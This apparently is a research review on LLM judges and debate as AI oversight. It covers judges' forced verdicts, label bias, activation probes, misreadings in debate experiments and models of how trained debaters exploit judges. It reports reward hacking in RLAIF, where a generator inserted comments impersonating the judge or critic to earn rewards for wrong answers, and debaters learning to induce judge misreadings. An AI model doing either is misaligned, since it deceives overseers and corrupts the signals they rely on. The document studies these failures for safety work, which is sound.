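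*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, June 2026) examined what judges do when "conflicting" is one of the permitted verdicts. The judges received factual claims and evidence that people had collected, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the reference label was "conflicting".

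The main test included 150 claims labeled "conflicting". The detailed instructions explained when to use that verdict, told the judges not to reduce a mixed case to one side, and gave three examples. A neutral version only named the four verdicts and described each in a few words. In a third condition, the judges had the detailed instructions but listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. The table shows how often each judge took a side on these claims.

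| Judge | Detailed instructions | Neutral instructions | Evidence listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% |

With the detailed instructions, the panel of older models took a side on 18.7% of the claims. When "conflicting" was not on the list of verdicts, it took a side on 88.7%. Allowing that verdict therefore made a large difference, but the wording of the instructions also mattered. The voting rule caused errors too. In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel wrongly took a side and all three votes were available, two models outvoted one that had declined to choose.

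Judges also took sides when there was too little evidence. On a second, artificially constructed dataset, three of the four judges took sides more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. Some models do the opposite in stance tests and overuse the neutral label.

Some of these verdicts may be defensible. In a trial review of 20 claims, one reviewer thought the conflict should stand for three claims, and another thought so for two different claims. Xu did not complete the planned full review, so the percentages measure only disagreement with the dataset's labels.

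An undecided option can reveal which verdicts depend on a forced choice, but not whether a judge that still takes a side has chosen correctly. An undecided verdict also doesn't prove that the judge understood both sides, since a judge that could not follow the exchange might give the same answer. Such a verdict can also be wrong. Listing the evidence first led GPT-5.6 Terra to take a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but also to wrongly call 11 more one-sided claims "conflicting".

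### Reasons that do not match the verdict

Two of the judges often took a side even though they could recognize the conflict. Xu showed each judge the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it contained substantial support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges' answers were too unreliable to support a conclusion. These results show what the models could recognize when asked, which may differ from what they considered when choosing a verdict.

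The lists of evidence show a mismatch more directly. After making its lists, GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the opposite side.

A judge's direct comparisons can also contradict its own scores. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers one at a time and also compare them directly. The scores and comparisons disagreed for 23.3% of the pairs, including cases where only one method produced a tie.

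A developer can check whether a judge's reasons match its verdict by hiding the verdict and asking a second reader which side the reasons favor. This would catch a judge that explains how Karl's news defeats Nora's point and then names Nora as the winner, but not one that invents good reasons for a verdict it reached in some other way.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple studied judges that may do this. They had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compare two summaries of a document. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries, which had the same meaning but slightly different wording. The researchers attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarization program. They also tried swapping the labels, omitting them, and using a placebo label that sounded credible but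 carried no information.

In one condition, the judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time. When they had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed it 5% to 22% of the time. The explanations also changed considerably between conditions, even when the verdict did not.

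The study is weaker evidence of an attachment to labels than these percentages suggest. With the ordinary prompt, exchanging the labels had almost no effect on the first verdict. None of the conditions asked the judges to reconsider without changing the labels, so the judges may have treated the new information as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A score that Tapwal and colleagues use for label influence reached its maximum with true labels, but it measures the share of changes that went in the label's direction, so even a small total change can produce the maximum. The notes also made the judges declare ties on 82% to 94% of equivalent summaries, compared with almost none before, which may partly explain their stability.

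A developer can test whether labels affect a verdict by repeating the comparison with the labels removed or swapped. If the verdict and the reasons both stay the same, the labels probably had little influence, but the reasons may still leave out what decided the verdict.

### Recovering a better judgment from inside the model

A judge's internal activations may contain information that its verdict does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for such information in *Opening LLM Judges* (September 2026), using 14 datasets and 64 open-weight evaluators, models whose parameters anyone can download. They tested 50 judges on the deliberately misleading part of a benchmark called LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time when averaged over both orders of the answers. Before averaging, agreement was 48.3%,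 because a bias toward one position had partly hidden a bias toward longer answers.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a judge's activations. It agreed with people 84.6% of the time without any change to the judge. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored about 80% on this benchmark, so the probe might have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. To test this, the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The probe still agreed with people 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. This result is better evidence than the original 84.6% that the activations contain information about quality.

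The table compares the probe with the verdicts, averaged over both orders, on five of the eight benchmarks where judges chose between two answers. The last column shows how well a classifier given only the answers' lengths predicts the human choice.

| Benchmark | Judges' verdicts | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading part | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
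| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% | 62% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 55.5% | 49% |

The probe helped most where length strongly predicted the human label. It gave practically no gain on JudgeBench and did worse than the verdicts on HH-RLHF. It also gave no advantage on two other benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 judges while they ran. Disabling a few components reduced the bias toward one position by 33% to 54%, while disabling random components reduced it by about 3%. These experiments show that parts of a model influence its verdict, but not that a judge used the information the probe found. The human labels record which answer people preferred, so the results cannot show whether a judge that put a speaker on the wrong side had internally read the argument correctly.

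A probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies do not provide for most closed models. It also needs human labels for training. Predicting order effects is easier because a developer can produce the training labels by swapping the answers. Shaik and colleagues trained probes to predict from a single run whether a swap would change the verdict. Given one pair of answers whose verdict would change and one whose verdict would not, the probes ranked the first as more likely to change between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could use this ranking to decide which cases to run in both orders, but Shaik and colleagues did not test how much work this would save.

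## What debate-judging experiments show about misreading

Between 2024 and 2026, four research groups tested debate as a way to supervise AI systems and measured how often judges reached the right verdict. None separately counted the times a judge misread which side an argument supported. Two groups sorted wrong verdicts by cause and a third classified how its judges reasoned, but their categories either combine misreading with other errors or leave it out. The four groups' results still put an upper limit on how much misreading could have happened and suggest where it might have gone uncounted.

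### The first error analyses

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which could read the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if the words appeared there. Without a debate, human judges picked the right answer from two options 60% of the time, while language model judges did no better than guessing. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and language model judges 76%.

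Khan and colleagues then examined all 161 wrong verdicts that people gave in the main test, after a debate or a consultancy. They read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and noted every error that contributed to each verdict. The table lists the main errors, and one verdict can count toward several rows.

| Error | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
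|---|---|---|
| Correct debater or consultant chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Correct debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% | – |
| Quotations could hardly demonstrate the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Debate was hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 9% | 1% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% | 3% |
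| Judge picked the wrong answer by accident | 4% | 3% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the incorrect consultant | – | 74% |

The study does not separate judges who misread an argument from those who overlooked evidence, so the fourth row includes both. People judged 12% of debates wrongly, so the two errors together contributed to about 3% of all their verdicts. Side reversals that led to a wrong verdict were probably rarer than that, although some may have occurred in the debates that were hard to follow. The analysis also would not count a judge who misread a speech but still chose the right answer.

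Khan and colleagues selected these 21 judges from 30 candidates, partly for the quality of their explanations, so the judges were careful readers. In some debates, the judges could question the debaters after each round, but this did not make the judges more accurate. If they had often been unsure which answer an argument supported, being able to ask should have helped.

Khan and colleagues did not sort the AI judges' errors in this way, and accuracy alone says little about misreading. Suppose a judge picks the right answer with probability *a* when it has the sides straight, and completely swaps the two sides in a share *s* of debates. A swap turns right verdicts into wrong ones and wrong verdicts into right ones, so

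accuracy = (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*)

A judge with 76% accuracy might never swap the sides and weigh the arguments correctly 76% of the time. It might also weigh them correctly 90% of the time but swap the sides in 17.5% of debates, or always weigh them correctly but swap the sides in 24%.

The judges may not have needed to follow the arguments closely. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' results, quotations alone improved accuracy more than quotations combined with arguments. In a survey during the study, 81% of the human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

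In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. But when the AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The researchers examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Half were about logic puzzles from the PrOntoQA dataset, and half were about questions from TruthfulQA, which can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

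| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Logic puzzles | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error by the judge | 11 | 1 |
| Ambiguous question | 0 | 6 |
| Weak arguments from the honest debater | 1 | 2 |
| Inattentive judge | 0 | 2 |
| Judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In both cases of inattention, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. The judge therefore misread the question, not which side a debater was arguing for.

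The logical errors are harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues found that the losing debater often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this information. A judge that mistook the rebuttal for support would have given the same wrong verdict as one that understood the rebuttal but could not follow its logic. Mistaking a rebuttal for support is possible in these puzzles because the researchers created wrong answers by changing "is" to "is not", or the reverse, in correct chains of reasoning. The two sides could therefore use almost the same words to argue about whether a cat named Fae is herbivorous.

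The judges in this study normally gave an answer without reasons. If the 24 verdicts came from that setting, the researchers had to infer the causes of the failures from the debates. Asking judges to reason before answering either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. This is weak evidence that careless reading was not the main problem. The sample contained only 24 verdicts, all of them failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the judge misread an argument.

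### Prior beliefs and distinct positions

Carro and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to separate what judges already believed from what they learned in a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and the discovery of planets around other stars. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study included 507 people in five experiments, some of which tested consultancy or group decisions.

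The table shows results for individual judges. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in the table had no assigned belief.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
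| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The percentages for GPT-5.2 fit a gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 198, and those for Claude Sonnet 4 fit a loss of 12 out of 190. The researchers showed each debate in two orders, so the verdicts in these totals are not all independent.

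Claude Sonnet 4 did at least as badly after consultancy as after debates, with its accuracy falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. In consultancy, a judge hears from only one expert and can't credit an argument to the wrong debater, so mixed-up sides aren't needed to explain Claude's decline after debates. Gemma's fall to the level of guessing is more ambiguous. A judge would do no better than guessing if it lost track of which side each debater was arguing for, but also if it found good and bad arguments equally convincing.

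Another part of the study gives clearer evidence about how judges weigh arguments. It used instructions to give Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false belief about each general topic. After the debates, Claude was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one. The debates were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The debates also moved Claude slightly further toward whichever belief it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to sway, and debates raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief.

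Some of this gap may exist because the models were following instructions to respond from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave them strong reasons to change. LaMarre's explanation of how conservatives understood Stephen Colbert suggests that beliefs can also affect what people take an argument to mean. A judge convinced that supersonic aircraft never existed might take a straightforward argument about them as hypothetical, but the verdicts don't show whether this happened.

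Carro and colleagues also took a precaution against debates in which the two sides are hard to tell apart. For example, one of their true statements is that the pandemic prevented the Event Horizon Telescope from taking a new picture of a black hole in 2020. The false alternative is that researchers suspended efforts to image black holes that year because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress. If a debater assigned the false statement talked only about the pandemic, its argument would support both statements.

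The researchers thought that two debaters might drift toward the same position and express it in different words, because developers train models to be truthful. So they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fits a broader position. In one example, the debater defending the false statement has to argue from the position that no one can photograph a black hole.

This rule probably makes it easier for judges to tell which side an argument supports. It applied to both debates and consultancies, so the results can't show how much it helped. Judges might misread more arguments in debates without such a rule.

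The rule also made it possible to ask some people about a related statement the debate had not covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Someone who had credited the arguments to the wrong sides would probably get the related question wrong too, but so would someone who understood the sides and found the false one more convincing.

### Groups of judges

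Several judges can correct each other's misreadings if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have an 80% chance of placing a sarcastic message on the right side. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three are copies of a model that always misreads the same messages, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found that voting worked well for people. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and with confidence-weighted votes it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Talking in small groups after reading a debate didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

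Voting did not significantly help panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs. Having three copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In seven-member panels that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these panels' members also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

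Judges in the minority sometimes gave in to the majority. In panels of seven Claude copies, minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the first group switched less often (11.1%) than the second (27.8%).

Discussion between judges could correct a misreading, for example if one judge pointed out that Nora, not Karl, had mentioned the library car park, but it could also spread one. Carro and colleagues measured how often judges changed their answers and how confident they were. These measures don't show whether a judge switched to the other judges' answer because it now read the debate differently or because it was outnumbered.

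### Debates about code and logic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model, the proposer, solves a programming or logic problem and defends its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves, for example by tracing the code, instead of relying on the debaters.

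| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

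The first three gains are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections. Five pairs of models are too few to show that this holds generally.

One of the failures comes closest to a documented misreading. The proposer's program should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but it printed 4. The critic correctly said that the program failed on this input but wrongly said that it printed 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then drew up a table in which the program printed 1 under a special rule for 0 that did not exist. The judge also argued against a distorted version of one of the critic's earlier points, and it rejected the critic's assessment with a confidence of 0.99.

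Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal stress in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the transcript contained the correct objection, but the judge did not check it against the code. The judge correctly identified the critic's side, since it wrote that the critic was wrong to call the program buggy, but it misrepresented both the program and the critic's argument. A test that measured only whether judges could name each debater's side would count this as a success.

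To find out how the judges reasoned, the researchers had Claude Opus classify the judges' explanations. The categories included checking the answer, repeating a debater's claims as if that were a check, accepting the proposer's framing of the problem, and building a case for a wrong verdict. No category recorded whether a judge had misread which side an argument supported, and no person checked a sample of the classifications.

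The experiment provides indirect evidence about whether judges misread replies to replies. In a shorter version, the judges saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the short and full versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. If longer exchanges had often confused these judges about who was arguing for what, the verdicts should have differed more.

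The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, was less consistent. Adding the later speeches changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them toward accepting the proposer's answer, but barely changed its overall error rate. It may have failed to follow the argument or been persuaded by the proposer's defense.

Debaters can misread each other too. In one logic problem, a critic worked out the right answer but misread a 6 in the proposer's identical answer as a 7. It objected to the 7 and kept objecting after the proposer quoted the correct row. A judge who understood this objection correctly could still reach the wrong verdict by trusting it.

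### When both debaters are wrong

In an earlier experiment, which Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026, two debaters each wrote a program and the judge decided whether both, only one, or neither was right. With GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the results were especially poor when neither program passed the tests. The judge correctly rejected both 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when each debater had defended its program without responding to the other.

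Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the judge's errors to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. One task in the original benchmark asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For January 1 to 10, both debaters' programs produced ten dates and the judge accepted both, but the test required nine, so the judge's reasonable verdict counted as an error.

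The February experiment used a version of the benchmark with some of these faults fixed. Any remaining faults affected the scores both with and without debate, so they can't explain the gap by themselves, but they could if debate made the judge better at recognizing correct programs that had failed a bad test.

Confusing the two debaters is also an unlikely explanation, because a judge that thinks both are right would reach the same verdict with their names exchanged. A judge could wrongly accept both if it mistook one debater's criticism of the other's program for praise, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

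In debate-judging experiments, showing the judge separate defenses of the programs changed 4.6% of the verdicts it gave from the programs alone, and showing it debates changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes after debates made the verdict worse. Researchers could search the transcripts of those debates for arguments that the judge attributed to the wrong side.

### Why fixed side labels may help

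Identifying the sides is only part of judging a debate. *Debatable Intelligence*, a 2025 benchmark by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, also requires judges to consider the strength and relevance of a speech's arguments, along with its organization, style and tone. Larger models came close to individual human judges in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgments differed substantially. A speech's single score depends on all these abilities, so a low score for a good speech could come from a failure in any of them.

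Debate experiments usually make the sides easy to identify. Kenton and colleagues named their debaters Alice and Bob and gave each of them one answer to defend throughout. A judge that knows Alice's answer can assume that each of her messages is meant to support it, even if the message is sarcastic, quotes Bob or only rebuts one of his rebuttals. In the Mill Street dispute, a judge given a label such as "Karl, against the closure" would know Karl's side without having to work out how his news about June affects the proposal.

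This may be one reason later replies did so little harm in the experiments on code and logic. Judges might make more mistakes on a forum, where nobody labels each name with a side. But this is a guess, because none of the four groups reports comparing the same debates with and without labels.

A label doesn't show when a speaker concedes a point. If Nora admitted that the library car park would shut in June, a judge relying on her label would count the admission in favor of the closure. Khan and colleagues' "verified" mark has a similar limit. It shows that a quotation appears in the story but not which answer it supports, so a debater could quote a real passage that helps its opponent.

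Labels protect less against misreading when debaters choose their own positions. Kenton and colleagues tested a format called open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other gets the opposite one. They reused debates with assigned sides and treated the debater whose answer matched the model's own choice as the one that had chosen, so the two debaters still disagreed in every case.

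In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer, and did so in 67% to 82% of debates, depending on the pair of models. A judge that took the name "critic" to mean the debater opposed the answer would have been wrong in most debates. The format guarded against this mistake by showing the judge the critic's position and forbidding debaters to switch sides. Without those safeguards, a critic could object to an answer at first, then accept the proposer's defense and support the answer. A judge that relied on the original position would then count the critic's final speech on the wrong side.

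Researchers could measure how much side labels help by showing the judge the same transcript with the labels intact, removed, or swapped. Each time, they could ask the judge which answer each speech supports before asking for a verdict. If the judge got the sides wrong, they could correct it and ask for a new verdict to see whether the misreading had affected the first one.

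## What misreadings do to oversight by debate

When developers use debate only to check answers, each misreading can make at most one verdict wrong. A recurring misreading can do more damage if developers also use the verdicts to train the debaters, because the debaters can learn to cause it.

### Random and systematic misreadings

Suppose a judge would choose the right answer with probability *a* if it always knew which side each argument supported, but it swaps the two sides in a share *e* of debates, whichever side is right. The formula given earlier for swapped sides then simplifies to

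accuracy = a − e(2a − 1)

If *a* is 0.80 and *e* is 0.05, accuracy falls to 0.77. In 100 debates, the five swaps make four right verdicts wrong and one wrong verdict right.

Misreadings can also fall mainly on the correct side. Refuting a false claim often means repeating it, so a judge that treats quoted words as the speaker's own view will mostly misread the debater who is doing the refuting. Suppose this makes the judge reject the right answer in a share *e* of the debates it would otherwise have judged correctly, and never rescues a wrong verdict. Then

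accuracy = a(1 − e)

At a misreading rate of 5%, the judge's accuracy is 0.76, almost the same as with random swaps. If training raised the rate to 30%, accuracy would fall to 0.56, not much better than a coin toss.

Random and systematic misreadings differ more when the judge votes several times. The table assumes that the judge weighs the arguments the same way in all three votes, that random swaps occur independently in each vote, and that a systematic misreading recurs in every vote.

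| Misreading | Rate | One vote | Majority of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swap | 5% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Correct side only | 5% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random swap | 30% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Correct side only | 30% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

All these numbers are illustrative, and the debate experiments did not measure *e*. The models tested on Weibo conversations reversed between 1.4% and 17.9% of messages, but *e* is a share of whole debates.

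### How training can make misreadings more common

Training rewards a debater when the judge picks its answer, which makes whatever the debater did more likely. With the judge above, a debater defending the right answer wins 80% of the time and one defending a wrong answer wins 20%. Random swaps in 5% of debates change this to 77% and 23%. The right answer still wins much more often, so training still favors it, but slightly less strongly.

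Suppose that a debater defending a wrong answer can make the judge misread its opponent in 30% of the debates it would have lost. It then wins 44% of the time, more than twice as often as before. At a misreading rate of 37.5%, right and wrong answers win equally often, and above that a debater does better by defending the wrong one. In general, right and wrong answers win equally often when *e* = 1 − 1/(2a).

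A debater can learn to exploit the judge's misreadings without detecting them, because it produces many different speeches and training reinforces those that win. If the judge mistakes quotation for agreement, for example, a debater might win more often by making many short, quotable false claims, because its opponent has to quote each one to refute it.

Even random swaps are harmless only if the debaters can't cause them. If a debater with a weak case learned to write so confusingly that the judge swapped the sides 30% of the time, it would win 38% of debates instead of 20%. Debaters can influence human judges in this kind of way too. In an October 2026 experiment, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rhetorical techniques shifted judges toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

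### An experiment in training debaters

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent makes it harder for an AI system to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's reward comes from another model's verdicts. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is given, without doing the task well.

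The researchers compared three ways of training a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the baseline, a generator called Alice wrote a solution and a judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic called Bob read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. The same model played Alice and Bob under different prompts. In the third version, a program rewarded Alice whenever her answer matched the known one. This version served as an approximate upper limit, since developers need a judge when they have no answer key.

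The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. If six votes accepted the solution, Alice received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

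To track how well the judge was doing, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejected, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepted, and FN the number of correct ones it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is more informative than accuracy here. If 75% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted almost everything would be right about 75% of the time, but its coefficient would be close to 0.

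In the baseline, the judge's coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward rose and, after a peak, her accuracy declined. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on problems held back from training were 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers:

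(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The gain at the peak is only about two percentage points. The stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

One trick Alice learned in the baseline was to insert comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, although the baseline had no Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. These comments coincided with high rewards for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the judge mistook the comments for someone else's words or was influenced by them in another way. With a critic present, Alice did not develop this habit, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

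### Limits on the critic

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic, Bob. Without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. The final experiments penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will normally lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

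Bob had no assigned answer, so the judge had to work out from his critique whether he thought the solution was right. One prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Another told him never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if he found no mistake, to name the part that deserved the closest attention. A judge could easily mistake that advice for an objection.

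Bob had an incentive to prefer this misreading because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Assuming that the critic objects would therefore have worked poorly early in training and fairly well later. A simple safeguard is to have the critic state its position separately, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

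Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often the judge misread Bob's position. If training had made such misreadings much more common, the judge's coefficient would probably have fallen, so its stability is indirect evidence that this didn't happen. A constant number of misreadings, however, would also have left the coefficient stable.

Some of the stability may also come from the training setup. The researchers trained the debating model with a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so she had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes experiments in which consultancy became less accurate as the AI agent became more capable, while debate did not. But debate barely did better than combining a fixed judge's answers over randomly masked images. This suggests that an opponent may help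 mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than by revealing the truth through argument.

Stances are also harder to misread in mathematics than in most disputes. A solution to an equation rarely contains sarcasm or quoted opinions, and the judge can check the work directly. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, judges may find it harder to separate sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

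Another experiment suggests why systematic errors spread. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the baseline's ability to persuade the judge suffered less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses carry over between questions more than mathematical skills do. A misreading triggered by wording would probably carry over too, since a debater that discovered it on one topic could use it on others.

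### When more votes or more judges help

How much extra votes help depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for this. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

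If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. If the judges always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and adding judges changes nothing. Comparing the two cases shows how many independent votes a panel is worth:

independent votes = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

| Votes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
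| 8 | 8 | 2.58 | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.26 | 1.42 | 1.05 |

The two columns on the right are realistic for repeated votes by one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on the LLMBar benchmark. Calculations that assumed independent errors missed the panels' actual accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while those that included the correlation missed by less than 1. The DeepMind experiment is consistent with these results, since Alice learned to exploit the judge even in the baseline, which also used eight votes.

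Combining different models into a panel of judges helps less than one might hope. Laddha and colleagues had 16 small models judge whether answers to benchmark questions were correct. Their best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and their best single judge 89.55%, a difference well within the margin of error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, panels drawn from different model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

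*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined high-confidence errors by Jev, the model that selects from fixed options. A panel of three general-purpose language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. This agreement could mean that the models share a weakness or that some of the reference labels are wrong.

None of these correlations is specifically about misread stances. Judges might share only some of those errors. For example, two models may both take deadpan sarcasm literally, while only one confuses speakers. A developer could test candidate judges on passages whose side is known, then combine judges that fail on different kinds of passage. Voting makes the result worse if most of the judges misread the same kind of passage. If three judges each have an independent 60% chance of misreading a message, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time.

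### What safety arguments assume about the judge

Proposals for using debate to oversee AI systems depend on assumptions about the judge's errors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe to use for AI research inside the company that built it. The danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. Their argument has four steps:

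1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. The system's work is limited enough that a small share of errors can't cause a disaster.

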